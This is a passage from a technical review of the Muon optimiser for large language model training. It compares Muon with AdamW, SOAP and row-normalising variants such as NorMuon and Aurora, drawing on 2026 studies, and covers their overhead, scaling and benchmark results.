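The Chinese company DeepSeek also uses Muon for most of the network in its latest models. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives faster convergence and better stability as the reasons. DeepSeek kept AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and a few small groups of parameters, and matched Muon's update size to AdamW's so it could reuse its AdamW settings. It trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Kimi K2. DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip, because its models normalise the queries and keys just before multiplying them, which keeps the logits from exploding.

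DeepSeek runs the Newton–Schulz iteration for ten rounds instead of five. The first eight use Muon's usual polynomial, which leaves the singular values scattered around 1. The last two bring them closer to 1 by replacing each value x with 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵. For example, a value of 0.70 becomes 0.97 after one round and 1.00 after the next.

The chip maker NVIDIA lists GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with Kimi K2 among the leading open models trained with Muon. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz* (Zhang, Amsel and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5's developers changed Muon to split some of the attention weights by head and orthogonalise each piece separately. This makes sense because each head does its own computation, but a similar split gave higher losses in the much smaller models tested in that paper. Results for "Muon" can therefore depend on choices that don't arise with AdamW.

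These runs show that Muon can train models with a trillion parameters on tens of trillions of tokens, and that several developers with a lot of money at stake prefer it, but they do not measure how much it saves. If AdamW would have needed 1.1 to 1.4 times as many tokens, Muon saved Moonshot AI between 1.6 and 6.2 trillion tokens of training on Kimi K2. The true saving could be outside that range, and measuring it would require a second run with AdamW, which would cost more than the first. Developers also copy one another, so adoption by five companies is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

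Closed laboratories disclose less. Microsoft used Muon for MAI-Base-2, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not say which optimisers they use for their main models. They may use Muon, something better or a well-tuned AdamW.

### NVIDIA's comparison at up to 72 billion parameters

The July 2026 study by Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA comes closest to a matched comparison at large scale. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion (3 billion active) and 72 billion (8 billion active, called 72B-A8B), using 1 or 3 trillion tokens. The larger comparisons with AdamW took about 5 × 10²² operations each, a sixtieth of Kimi K2's total but far more than any controlled comparison described so far.

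The standard batch was 25 million tokens, and the largest was 100 million. Batches this large are less extreme for a mixture-of-experts model than they seem. The 72B-A8B model sends each token to 6 of its 512 experts, so the average expert receives only about 300,000 tokens from a batch of 25 million, while the attention layers process all of them. A very large batch is therefore mainly a problem for the layers that every token shares, which hold a minority of the parameters.

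Large batches are useful because they shorten training by reducing the number of serial steps. A run of 3 trillion tokens takes about 120,000 steps with batches of 25 million tokens and 40,000 with batches of 75 million.

Khona and colleagues found that, at the standard batch size, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW, with fewer spikes. Muon also worked well with larger batches. The 72B-A8B model reached a lower loss with Muon and batches of 50 million tokens than with AdamW and batches of 25 million. Training the 30-billion-parameter model with Muon was stable at 75 million tokens per batch, and training another model of that size was stable at 100 million with either Muon or SOAP.

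AdamW got worse when the batch grew, but the evidence is thin. Only one AdamW run exceeded the standard batch size. It trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, with 50 million tokens per batch. As they did for Muon, the researchers started with small batches, enlarged them in stages, and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which keeps the random part of each step about equally large. They did not retune β₁, β₂ or ε. With β₁ unchanged, doubling the batch makes the momentum average cover twice as many tokens, so settings that suit batches of 25 million tokens may be poor at 50 million. The study shows that AdamW failed to scale with these settings, but it doesn't rule out that AdamW could scale with others.

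The test scores are mixed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the batch size in tokens after each optimiser.

| Test | 30B: AdamW, 25M | 30B: Muon, 25M | 30B: Muon, 75M | 72B: AdamW, 25M | 72B: Muon, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Programming, average of four tests | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
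| Mathematics, average of two tests | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense, average of four tests | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Khona and colleagues write that Muon consistently matches or beats AdamW, but in their largest model AdamW scored higher in mathematics, by 80.2% to 75.6% on a set of 500 competition problems and by 87.9% to 86.0% on school mathematics. Muon's clearest win in that model was in programming. In the smaller model, Muon led in mathematics and the two optimisers did equally well in programming at the same batch size, so neither pattern looks like a stable property of the optimiser. The runs at 72 billion parameters also differed in more than the optimiser, because the Muon run used larger batches and built them up in stages.

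This study does not establish a single speedup for Muon over AdamW. The researchers matched update sizes instead of tuning each optimiser separately, which may have favoured AdamW at the standard batch size because its settings came from NVIDIA's earlier models. At larger batches, leaving β₁ and β₂ untuned probably favoured Muon. Converting the gap in loss into a speedup would also require knowing how much longer AdamW must train to close it, and the study did not fit a curve to estimate this. Its best evidence is that Muon still had a lower loss than AdamW at 72 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens.

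### How SOAP became stable

SOAP did not work at this scale in its original form. The standard code recomputes the eigenvectors of L and R every ten steps, without using the latest gradient. Early in a run with large batches, the loss landscape changes so fast that these eigenvectors are out of date when SOAP applies them. In a 621-million-parameter model with batches of 12.5 million tokens, the gradients swung and the loss spiked after each swing, though the swings eventually died away. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the swings persisted and training diverged.

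Khona and colleagues eliminated the spikes by updating the eigenvectors at every step and including the current gradient in the calculation. Updating at every step was not enough by itself. With both changes, SOAP's loss matched Muon's.

A further change, taken from a method called KL-Shampoo, made training even steadier. Standard SOAP builds L by averaging GGᵀ. KL-SOAP averages GR⁻¹Gᵀ instead, and changes R in the corresponding way. Suppose G has a singular value σ, and let a and b be the matching eigenvalues of L and R. The averages settle where ab = σ², so if a and b are equal, both are σ. In standard SOAP, both would be σ². For the example gradient with singular values 3 and 1, the eigenvalues of L are then 3 and 1 instead of 9 and 1.

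The difference matters when singular values vary widely. If the largest is 10,000 times the smallest, the eigenvalues of L differ by a factor of 10,000 with KL-SOAP but by 100 million in the standard version, which is more than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can resolve.

KL-SOAP did slightly better than Muon in the 30-billion-parameter model, and Khona and colleagues recommend it where memory is plentiful. They base that recommendation on loss per token and don't report KL-SOAP's training speed, although it has to update two sets of eigenvectors for each matrix at every step. Their distributed code also did not yet fully support KL-SOAP on matrices split across several chips. In the comparison, each chip applied the optimiser only to its own piece of each matrix, so neither KL-SOAP nor Muon ran in its full form.

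### How much arithmetic Muon adds

Muon's extra arithmetic is easy to estimate. For a square weight matrix with n rows and n columns, each round of the Newton–Schulz iteration takes three matrix multiplications of 2n³ operations each. Five rounds take 30n³. Training the same matrix on a batch of B tokens takes about six operations per weight per token, or 6n²B. The overhead is therefore

30n³ / 6n²B = 5n/B

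The overhead is five times the width divided by the batch size in tokens. For a rectangular matrix, the shorter side replaces the width, and the factor falls from 5 towards 3.3 as the longer side grows. The overhead does not depend on the number of layers, since each layer adds to both the extra compute and the compute it is measured against.

The formula gives an overhead of 0.08% for NVIDIA's dense model, which has a width of 4,096 and batches of 25 million tokens, and 47% for a model with a width of 384 and batches of 4,096 tokens. The overhead rises in proportion to the number of rounds. DeepSeek's ten rounds would double both figures, and the sixteen that Khona and colleagues used would raise the figure for NVIDIA's model to 0.26%.

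Muon adds proportionally more computation for a mixture-of-experts model, because it orthogonalises every expert at every step but each token trains only a few. *Gram Newton-Schulz* gives the dimensions of Kimi K2's expert matrices as 7,168 by 2,048. Orthogonalising them in five rounds takes about 47,000 operations per parameter, or 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per step for 1.1 trillion parameters. Training on a batch of 67 million tokens takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, so Muon adds about 0.4% to the computation.

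Orthogonalisation adds a larger share to training time than to arithmetic. *Gram Newton-Schulz* estimates that it would take 1.7–2.2% of Kimi K2's pretraining time on a cluster of 2,048 chips. In that design, eight groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, and each group repeats the same orthogonalisation because sharing the results would usually take too much communication. The paper assumes, optimistically, that most of the optimiser's work happens while the chips are busy with other parts of the step.

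The same source estimates 17% for fine-tuning Llama 3 70B, a dense model, with batches of 131,000 tokens. Fine-tuning usually involves small batches, so a developer could reasonably choose Muon for pretraining and consider its overhead only when fine-tuning. Low-precision training also increases the optimiser's share, because developers can speed up the main computation by using 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, but Newton–Schulz needs 16 bits.

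### Cheaper orthogonalisation

Better algorithms reduce this extra computation without changing what Muon does. The standard Newton–Schulz code multiplies the full rectangular matrix X ten times. *Gram Newton-Schulz* does most of its multiplications on the smaller square matrix XXᵀ and uses X only a few times. Since XXᵀ is symmetric, the chip can compute half of it and copy the rest. For an n × 4n matrix, the number of arithmetic operations falls from 90n³ to 38n³, or by 58%.

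In exact arithmetic the result is identical, but rounding errors in the first version caused loss spikes and eventually infinite values in a 430-million-parameter model. Recomputing XXᵀ from X after the second round solved the problem. The stable version took 40–50% less time than the standard code, and its final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was within 0.01 of the standard code's. At Kimi K2's batch size, where this step takes 2% of training time, halving it saves only 1%. In the fine-tuning example it would save about 8%.

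### Whole matrices on many chips

Communication is often a bigger problem than arithmetic. Engineers divide a large model's weights among many chips, and AdamW works however they are divided. Muon has to compute XXᵀ, and each entry is the dot product of two rows of the matrix X. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the rows, most pairs of rows are on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data.

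The simplest solution is to give each chip whole matrices to update. DeepSeek does this, as does Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large models. Because matrices differ in size, the chips get unequal loads. For the layers that every token shares, DeepSeek evens out the loads with a packing algorithm and fills the remaining gaps with padding. The padding usually takes less than 10% extra memory. DeepSeek also sends the experts' gradients between chips as 16-bit numbers, which halves that traffic.

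Some matrices are so large that they have to be split across several chips during the main computation. NVIDIA offers three ways to handle them. Each chip can collect the whole matrix once and run the full Newton–Schulz iteration itself, which suits slow networks. The chips can instead divide the multiplications and exchange results in every round, which suits large matrices. Or each chip can orthogonalise only its own piece, which needs no communication but slightly changes the optimiser.

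Megatron's measured speeds show how small the loss can be. The figures are in trillions of operations per second per chip.

| Model | Chips | AdamW | Muon: training the model | Muon: orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 256 | 1,051 | 1,029 | 51 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 8 | 713 | 686 | 35 |

Muon slows useful work by 2% for Kimi K2 and 4% for Qwen3, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its orthogonalisation step keeps the chips busier but processes no text, so adding the last two columns would wrongly make Muon look faster than AdamW. Orthogonalisation makes up about 5% of all arithmetic here, far more than the 0.4% calculated for Kimi K2's real batches, so larger batches should reduce the slowdown further. On the other hand, the test used 256 chips, far fewer than a developer would use for the full run.

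Muon's overhead is larger in other set-ups. Akhtar and colleagues cite MuonBP, a 2025 method in which chips mostly orthogonalise their own pieces of each matrix and only occasionally combine the whole matrix. It ran 8% faster than ordinary Muon on an 8-billion-parameter model whose matrices were spread over several chips, so ordinary Muon must have been losing at least that much to communication and repeated work.

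### When AdamW wins on time

Two other 2026 studies found that AdamW can beat Muon in elapsed time. Akhtar and colleagues compared them on a single chip, using small image classifiers and language models with 17.7 million and 33.6 million parameters. They tried 23 settings for each optimiser on each task, then ran the best setting five times.

With equal data, Muon beat AdamW every time. Its test loss was 4.8% lower for the smaller language model and 7.0% lower for the larger. But Muon processed text at only 38% of AdamW's speed in the smaller model and 47% in the larger. With equal training time, AdamW's final loss was 3.6% lower than Muon's in the smaller model and 0.7% lower in the larger, though the 0.7% difference could be chance. Muon still did better on images, where its lead per example was large enough to make up for its slower steps.

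The extra arithmetic explains little of this slowdown. Muon handled only 42% of the weights in the larger language model, and by the operation count above, Newton–Schulz should have added about 15% to the total operations. Yet the optimiser took 56% of the training time. In the smaller model, Newton–Schulz should have added about 7%, but the optimiser took 63% of the time. Small matrices probably leave most of the chip idle between instructions, although Akhtar and colleagues did not measure this. They used Muon's reference code, and they warn against applying their time results to larger models or faster implementations.

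In the second study, *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, researchers at Meta trained image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters on 256 chips, so the results are harder to dismiss as a small-model effect. Muon lowered the loss per step and improved the best score on FD-DINO, a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, by 13–19%. But AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time at all four model sizes. At 1.3 billion parameters, a Muon step took 1.87 times as long as an AdamW step. Across the four sizes, the optimiser's own computation took up 41–45% of each Muon step.

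The cause was how Meta divided the work. Each chip held some rows of every matrix. To update its rows, each chip collected the complete matrix, ran the full Newton–Schulz iteration on it and kept only its own rows of the result. Assigning each matrix to one chip, as Megatron does, would avoid repeating the calculation on every chip.

Meta's researchers instead ran Newton–Schulz only every third step. At the other two steps, they scaled each row of the momentum matrix (or each column, if the matrix was tall) to a fixed length, which needs hardly any communication. This shortened the average step by 16–24%, and the best image scores were either better than ordinary Muon's or within 0.5% of them. Unlike *Gram Newton-Schulz*, the method changes the updates themselves, so it would need to be tested separately on other kinds of model.

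Batch size and implementation explain most of the difference between these results.

| Setting | Batch | How the chips orthogonalise | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, pretraining (estimate) | 67 million tokens | Each copy of the model divides the work | About 2% of training |
| Kimi K2 and Qwen3 in Megatron | – | Each chip updates whole matrices | 2–4% less useful work per second |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuning (estimate) | 131,000 tokens | Each chip updates a few layers | 17% of training |
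| Image generators, 1.3–15 billion parameters | 4,096 images | Every chip repeats all the work | 41–45% of each step |
| Language models, 18–34 million parameters | 4,096 tokens | One chip, reference code | 56–63% of training |

The speedup in time is the speedup in tokens multiplied by the relative speed of training. At Megatron's measured speeds, a token speedup of 1.4 times becomes a time speedup of 1.35 to 1.37 times. If Wen and colleagues' lowest figure of 1.1 times is right for large models, the time speedup is 1.06 to 1.08 times, and the overhead uses up a quarter to a half of the gain. In Akhtar and colleagues' larger language model, Muon would have needed a token speedup of 2.1 times to break even on time.

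The overhead can also become significant in very large clusters. In the Kimi K2 estimate, orthogonalisation takes 0.3 seconds of a step that lasts 14 to 18 seconds on 2,048 chips. With eight times as many chips and the same batch, the main computation would take about 2 seconds, but orthogonalisation would still take 0.3, or 12–15% of the total. A developer could avoid this by dividing the orthogonalisation among more chips, which would require more communication, or by using larger batches. Muon's tolerance of large batches may therefore be as valuable to such a developer as its saving in tokens.

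## What goes wrong with rectangular matrices, and what does fixing it gain?

Muon can leave some neurons almost untrained, because orthogonalising a tall matrix does not give its rows updates of equal size. In dense models with 1.4 and 6.4 billion parameters, evening out the row updates lowers the loss by about as much as 10% more compute would. Tilde Research, which published an optimiser called Aurora for this purpose in 2026, at first claimed a far larger gain. In an independent test, Aurora did no better than an older and simpler fix.

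### Why the rows come out uneven

The tall matrices that matter most are in a transformer's feed-forward layers. Each of these layers widens the signal, transforms each number in it separately and narrows it again. Each number in the widened signal comes from one neuron. If a layer widens 4,096 numbers to 16,384, its "up" matrix, which does the widening, has 16,384 rows, one per neuron, and 4,096 columns. Many recent models also have a "gate" matrix of the same shape.

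If a matrix has m rows and n columns, with m larger than n, the rows of its polar factor can't all have length one. Its n columns all have length one, so the squares of all its entries add up to n, but m rows of length one would make them add up to m. The squared row lengths therefore average n/m, or 1/4 in the layer above, and orthogonalisation does nothing to make them equal. Square and wide matrices avoid the problem because every row of their exact polar factor has length one.

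The squared length of a row in the polar factor is its leverage score. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, prove a limit on it:

leverage of row i ≤ (length of row i of M)² / σ²

The momentum matrix M has singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and σ is its smallest singular value. Row i of M is row i of U, scaled by a factor of at least σ and then rotated, so row i of U is at most 1/σ times as long as row i of M. A neuron with little momentum therefore gets a small update, unless σ is also tiny.

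For example, let M have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Both singular values are √1.01, or about 1.005, so Muon's step is M divided by 1.005. Its squared row lengths are 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, so the last two rows are still a tenth as long as the first two. Setting every squared length to 0.5 instead gives the rows (0.71, 0), (0, 0.71), (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71). The columns are still perpendicular and of length one, so this step is just as orthogonal as Muon's, but it moves all four neurons equally. The predicted fall in loss is smaller, at 1.56 compared with 2.01 for Muon.

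AdamW would have moved the four rows equally on its first step, because it divides each entry by its own size. *NorMuon* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in a real model with 1.1 billion parameters, where AdamW's updates were much more even across neurons than Muon's. Replacing AdamW with Muon therefore loses some of this useful evenness.

### How a neuron stops learning

In a layer with a gate, a neuron's output for the input x is

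h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are the neuron's rows in the gate and up matrices, and SiLU is a smooth function that keeps large positive numbers and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The "down" matrix then multiplies h by a column that belongs to this neuron. No other row affects h.

The gradient for u is proportional to SiLU(g · x) and shrinks when the neuron's column in the down matrix is small. A neuron with a weak gate and a small column therefore gets a small gradient. Muon turns this into a small update, so the neuron stays weak. In Dewulf and colleagues' models trained with Muon, leverage scores split into two groups, one near n/m and one near zero. Neurons in the second group collapsed early in training and never recovered.

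They also looked for dead neurons in two public models trained with Muon. They ran text through each model and accumulated the momentum without changing the weights. They counted a neuron as dead if its leverage was below 1% of the average in both the up and gate matrices and its output was below 5% of the layer's median.

Rnj-1, a dense model from Essential AI with 8.3 billion parameters, had about 5,630 dead neurons out of 524,288, or 1.1%. They were concentrated in the early layers, and after the tenth layer the share stayed below 0.1%. Almost all of them were dead on web text, code and mathematics alike, so they were not specialised for one kind of input. Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model with 33 billion parameters, has a single dense feed-forward layer at the start, and 28.6% of the 8,192 neurons in it were dead.

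Dewulf and colleagues call this check preliminary. They examined only finished models and did not repeat the check on models trained with AdamW, which might also have dead neurons. Their own training runs are better evidence that Muon is responsible, because the dead neurons disappeared when the researchers evened out the rows.

The dead neurons are also too few to explain a large saving. Reviving 1% of Rnj-1's neurons would be like making its feed-forward layers 1% wider. If evening out the rows helps as much as 10% more compute, most of the benefit probably comes from neurons that learn too slowly rather than dead ones, unless the early layers matter far more than you'd expect from their size.

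*MeqMuon* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2026) shows how common milder unevenness is. It measures the row sizes in Muon's updates for a 350-million-parameter model and divides their standard deviation by the mean row size. About a seventh of the way through training, this ratio for the gate matrices was 0.53 in the first layer, 0.13 in a middle layer and 0.20 in the last. All three had been higher earlier in the run.

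Mixture-of-experts models with many small experts largely escape the problem. Each expert in Kimi K2, for example, has 2,048 neurons that take 7,168 inputs each, so its up matrix is wide and every neuron's row gets an update of length one. The expert's down matrix is tall, but each neuron has a column in it, and every column's update also has length one. Consistent with this, Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in Laguna-XS.2's experts. Since experts hold most of the parameters in many of the largest current models, those models may gain less from this fix than the dense models in the experiments below.

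### NorMuon, U-NorMuon and Aurora

NorMuon, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, was an early fix. After orthogonalisation, it divides each row by the square root of a running average of that row's squared entries, then rescales the whole update to the typical size of an AdamW update. It stores only one extra number per row. Li and colleagues reported that it trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model 11.3% more efficiently than Muon, with steps that took 3% longer than AdamW's.

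However, equalising the rows afterwards usually spoils the orthogonalisation. The four-row example doesn't show this because its rows happen to pair up. With the three rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), Muon's step has squared row lengths of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.02. Setting them all to 2/3 changes the singular values from 1 and 1 to 1.15 and 0.82.

Dewulf and colleagues first simplified NorMuon into U-NorMuon, which evens out row lengths only in tall matrices, uses the current lengths instead of a running average, and keeps the overall size of the polar factor. In a 340-million-parameter model, the final loss was 2.591 with Muon, 2.577 with NorMuon and 2.561 with U-NorMuon. The difference between NorMuon and U-NorMuon is uncertain, because their table also lists a run that used NorMuon's normalisation settings and reached 2.564.

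Li and colleagues had found that evening out square and wide matrices helps as well. The two groups may disagree because Li and colleagues orthogonalised less precisely, using five rounds of the Newton–Schulz iteration, while Dewulf and colleagues used a more exact method. Shi and colleagues found that the rows of some square matrices were still clearly uneven after five rounds but almost equal after twenty. When the orthogonalisation is precise, only the tall matrices need correcting.

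Aurora tries to satisfy both conditions at once. For a tall matrix with momentum G, it looks for the update U that solves

maximise ⟨G, U⟩ subject to UᵀU = I and (length of each row)² = n/m

The product ⟨G, U⟩ is the predicted fall in loss, and UᵀU = I requires perpendicular columns of length one. Without the condition on the rows, the answer would be Muon's polar factor. No simple formula gives the answer with it, so Aurora alternates between the two conditions:

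1. Divide the momentum by the square root of its summed squares, and call the result X.
2. Divide each row of X by its length and multiply it by √(n/m).
3. Replace X with its polar factor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually for two or three rounds in total.

In step 2, the actual algorithm divides each row by a weighted geometric mean of its current length and the previous round's divisor, which helps the process converge.

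Without that softening, the squared row lengths in the three-row example become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50 after one round and 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60 after two, approaching 2/3 each. To keep the matrix orthogonal, the first two rows gradually turn away from the third, by 15 degrees in total. Each round ends by taking a polar factor, so Aurora's result is almost exactly orthogonal, with rows of approximately equal length.

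Dewulf and colleagues prove that the alternation converges if it starts close enough to a well-behaved solution. But an update can meet both conditions without being the one that lowers the loss most. They also built a slower version, Riemannian-Aurora, that searches for the best such update directly, and its updates tended to be better aligned with the gradient. They used it only as a check because it has to work with m × m matrices.

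Aurora computes a polar factor in every round, while Muon computes only one. The table shows training speed in thousands of tokens per second per chip.

| Model | Chips | Muon | Aurora, 2 rounds | Aurora, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 1 | 56.3 | 47.3 | 41.8 |
| 340 million | 8 | 88.2 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| 1.1 billion | 1 | 23.4 | 17.7 | 14.7 |
| 1.1 billion | 8 | 36.1 | 35.8 | 35.5 |

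With eight chips, which can overlap the extra work with communication, Aurora is only 1–2% slower. The slowdown on one chip is strangely large. At the stated batch size of 4 million tokens, two-round Aurora would add 55 seconds to each step of the larger model, although orthogonalisation should be well under 1% of the arithmetic. The single-chip test may have updated the weights more often than once every 4 million tokens, or its code may have been slow.

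### When equal rows slow training down

Evening out the rows does not always help. *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) proves that in the worst case NorMuon needs more steps than Muon by a factor proportional to m, the number of rows. The proof uses a gradient whose rows all point the same way, with one row m times as long as each of the others. Muon's step points in exactly the same direction as this gradient. Making the rows equal in length reduces the alignment between step and gradient to about 2/√m, which is 3% for 4,096 rows.

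They saw the same effect in a small regression problem in which each row of the target is smaller than the one before. With 512 rows, Muon reduced the loss by a factor of about 500,000 in 1,000 steps, and NorMuon by about 13,000.

In the regression problem, a row has a small gradient because it has little left to learn, so a full-sized step overshoots. In a language model, a neuron in a feed-forward layer may have a small gradient because it is nearly inactive, in which case a larger step can bring it back into use. Zhang and Lin do not settle on an explanation, but their measurements in a 286-million-parameter model suggest that the drawback is temporary. After the first few hundred steps, NorMuon's updates to the feed-forward matrices matched the momentum slightly better than Muon's did. Dewulf and colleagues also found that the momentum itself becomes more even under U-NorMuon, which leaves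 less to correct.

### Does a more exact polar factor lower the loss?

Aurora is designed on the assumption that precise orthogonalisation is worth preserving. Dewulf and colleagues tested this by training the 340-million-parameter model with plain Muon and four ways of computing the polar factor. The error of each computed factor is the size of its difference from the exact polar factor, divided by the size of the exact factor.

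| Method | Rounds | Mean error | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon's usual polynomial | 5 | 0.156 | 2.607 |
| Polar Express | 8 | 0.030 | 2.584 |
| CANS | 12 | 0.029 | 2.583 |
| Full singular value decomposition | – | 0.002 | 2.577 |

Replacing the usual polynomial with CANS lowered the loss by 0.024, almost as much as switching from Muon to U-NorMuon did. By the rule of thumb that compute varies as loss to the power −20, this is a 1.2 times compute speedup. CANS takes 24 matrix multiplications instead of 15, but the difference hardly matters with large batches. If the result holds generally, comparisons that used the standard five rounds have understated how well Muon can perform.

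Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Zhang and Lin found that going from three rounds of Polar Express to five clearly helped a 1.38-billion-parameter model, but going from five to seven made little difference. In *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) switched a small image classifier from three rounds of the usual polynomial to seven rounds of a polynomial that converges, and its average accuracy over 20 runs stayed at 93.5%. Kaon, the optimiser with random singular values, also came close to Muon's loss.

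These results are compatible if precision matters only up to a point. Polar Express adapts its polynomial from round to round, so five rounds of it may be precise enough, while five rounds of Muon's usual polynomial may not be. The further gain of 0.006 from exact decomposition may not be real, because apparently the same method, Muon with CANS, finished at 2.591 in the comparison with U-NorMuon and 2.583 elsewhere, a difference of 0.008.

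### Aurora's own results

For their main comparison, Dewulf and colleagues trained models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, about 15 times the Chinchilla amount for the smaller model and 4.5 times for the larger. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | Muon | NorMuon | U-NorMuon | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million, average of eight tests | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
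| 1.1 billion, average of eight tests | 56.0 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
| 1.1 billion, MMLU only | 29.7 | 30.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 |
| 1.1 billion, average of the other seven | 59.7 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 59.8 |

Nearly all of Aurora's gain at 1.1 billion parameters comes from MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Aurora and Muon score about the same on the other seven tests. Muon also beats NorMuon and U-NorMuon on average, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that uneven rows make it perform worse. At 340 million parameters, Aurora's gain is smaller but spread across more tests. Excluding MMLU makes that gain slightly larger, with the average score rising from 48.6 to 49.6.

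MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and all four smaller models scored between 24% and 26%. The jump may have happened because a model can gain many points at once when it learns how to choose among lettered answers. A minor difference in training could decide whether it learns this by the end of the run. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a swing of similar size favoured Muon, which scored 70.6% to NorMuon's 60.9%.

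Dewulf and colleagues report one score per optimiser and mention no repeat runs, so it is unclear whether the MMLU gain is reliable. When Zhang and Lin trained a model of similar size three times with Muon, its score on one test had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and its average over ten tests varied by 0.4 points.

Aurora's lead in wider layers is more informative, because it follows from the theory. In a wider layer, n/m is smaller, so orthogonalisation lets the row lengths differ more. Dewulf and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers of the 340-million-parameter model and trained each version with both optimisers. Aurora's lead in loss grew with each increase in width. A developer would benefit only if wide layers were a good use of parameters. The experiment does not test that, because widening the layers also made the models larger.

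### Independent tests

Zhang and Lin, at Columbia University, compared Aurora with several alternatives. They trained the 286-million-parameter model on 2.2 billion tokens and the 1.38-billion-parameter model on 7.7 billion.

| Optimiser | Treatment of tall matrices | Loss, 286 million | Loss, 1.38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | None | 2.7311 | 2.3587 |
| MuonEq-R | Evens out rows once, before orthogonalising | 2.7305 | 2.3587 |
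| Muon+ | Evens out columns and then rows, afterwards | 2.7265 | 2.3483 |
| NorMuon | Evens out rows afterwards, with a running average | 2.7248 | 2.3442 |
| Aurora | Alternates, two rounds | 2.7237 | 2.3435 |

Aurora's lead over NorMuon is about 0.001, which is roughly how much identical runs vary. Aurora also reached the target of a public speedrun contest only 25 steps sooner than NorMuon. Keeping the update precisely orthogonal therefore seems to add little once its rows are even in size.

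The lead over Muon is much larger than chance would explain. By the same rule of thumb, Aurora's compute speedup over Muon is 1.06 times in the smaller model and 1.14 times in the larger. Zhang and Lin also ran NorMuon for longer, on 14.6 billion tokens, and its average over three runs implies a speedup of 1.10 times. At 6.4 billion parameters, with one run each, the speedup is 1.12 times. NorMuon did not show the jump on MMLU that Aurora did. It scored 33.3%, the same as Muon, in the longer runs, and 36.4% to Muon's 36.2% at 6.4 billion parameters.

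This gain held up better under tuning than the gain from scaled weight decay did. When each optimiser used the best of four learning rates, NorMuon led Muon by 0.0135 at 1.38 billion parameters, compared with 0.0145 when both used the same rate. NorMuon also led at all three weight decays tested. Both optimisers did best at the lowest weight decay, so neither was fully tuned, but NorMuon still led by 0.013 there.

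Zhang and Lin then applied NorMuon to one kind of matrix at a time. Applying it only to the feed-forward input matrices gave 96% of the full gain, only to the feed-forward output matrices 86%, and only to the attention matrices 10%. The first two shares add up to 182%, so the two corrections must largely fix the same fault. That fits the account of weak neurons, because strengthening either a neuron's input row or its output column would increase the gradient that reaches the other.

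Shi and colleagues found a much smaller gain. They trained six models with 60 million to 500 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. NorMuon reached a lower loss than Muon on five of them, by 0.002 to 0.005, and a slightly higher loss on the sixth. The five improvements are about what 1–3% more compute would give. Together with Zhang and Lin's results, this suggests that the gain may grow with model size, but the two groups used different text, architectures and code.

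None of these tests rules out a larger benefit from Aurora in long runs. Zhang and Lin's 1.38-billion-parameter Aurora run was trained on less than a tenth as much text as Tilde's 1.1-billion-parameter run. Neurons that die early stay dead for the rest of training, and the harm could build up over a longer run. Repeating the 100-billion-token comparison with several runs per optimiser would show whether Aurora helps more in long runs.

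### The "100x data efficiency" claim

Tilde's launch post for Aurora advertised "100x data efficiency". The paper does not repeat the phrase and attributes the differences between its scores and the post's to improved hyperparameters. On the curve fitted to Wen and colleagues' AdamW runs at 1.2 billion parameters, a model trained on 4.5 times the Chinchilla amount of text would have to lower its loss by 0.10 to match one trained on 100 times as much text. The larger gains measured so far from evening out the rows are reductions in loss of 0.015 to 0.030, which on that curve would match training on 1.3 to 1.9 times as many tokens. The factor of 100 more likely reflects a comparison with other developers' models, which would also differ in their training text and architecture.

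## How much has been gained since Muon?

In a public contest between optimisers, the best entries need about 17% fewer steps than a well-tuned Muon, a speedup of 1.2 times. AdamW's entry needs 1.7 times as many steps as Muon but looks poorly tuned, and a better version of Adam needs only 1.5 times as many. Many of the recent gains come from controlling the size of the weights and from averaging gradients over a longer stretch of training.

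### The optimiser track of modded-nanoGPT

modded-nanoGPT is a public repository, started by Keller Jordan, where contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss. The main contest counts time, and contestants may change the model as well as the optimiser. A separate optimiser track, Track 3, fixes the model, the text and the training script. The score is the number of steps a run takes to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text. A method that is slow in elapsed time is welcome if it needs fewer steps, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explains. Every step processes 524,288 tokens, so a speedup in steps is also a speedup in tokens.

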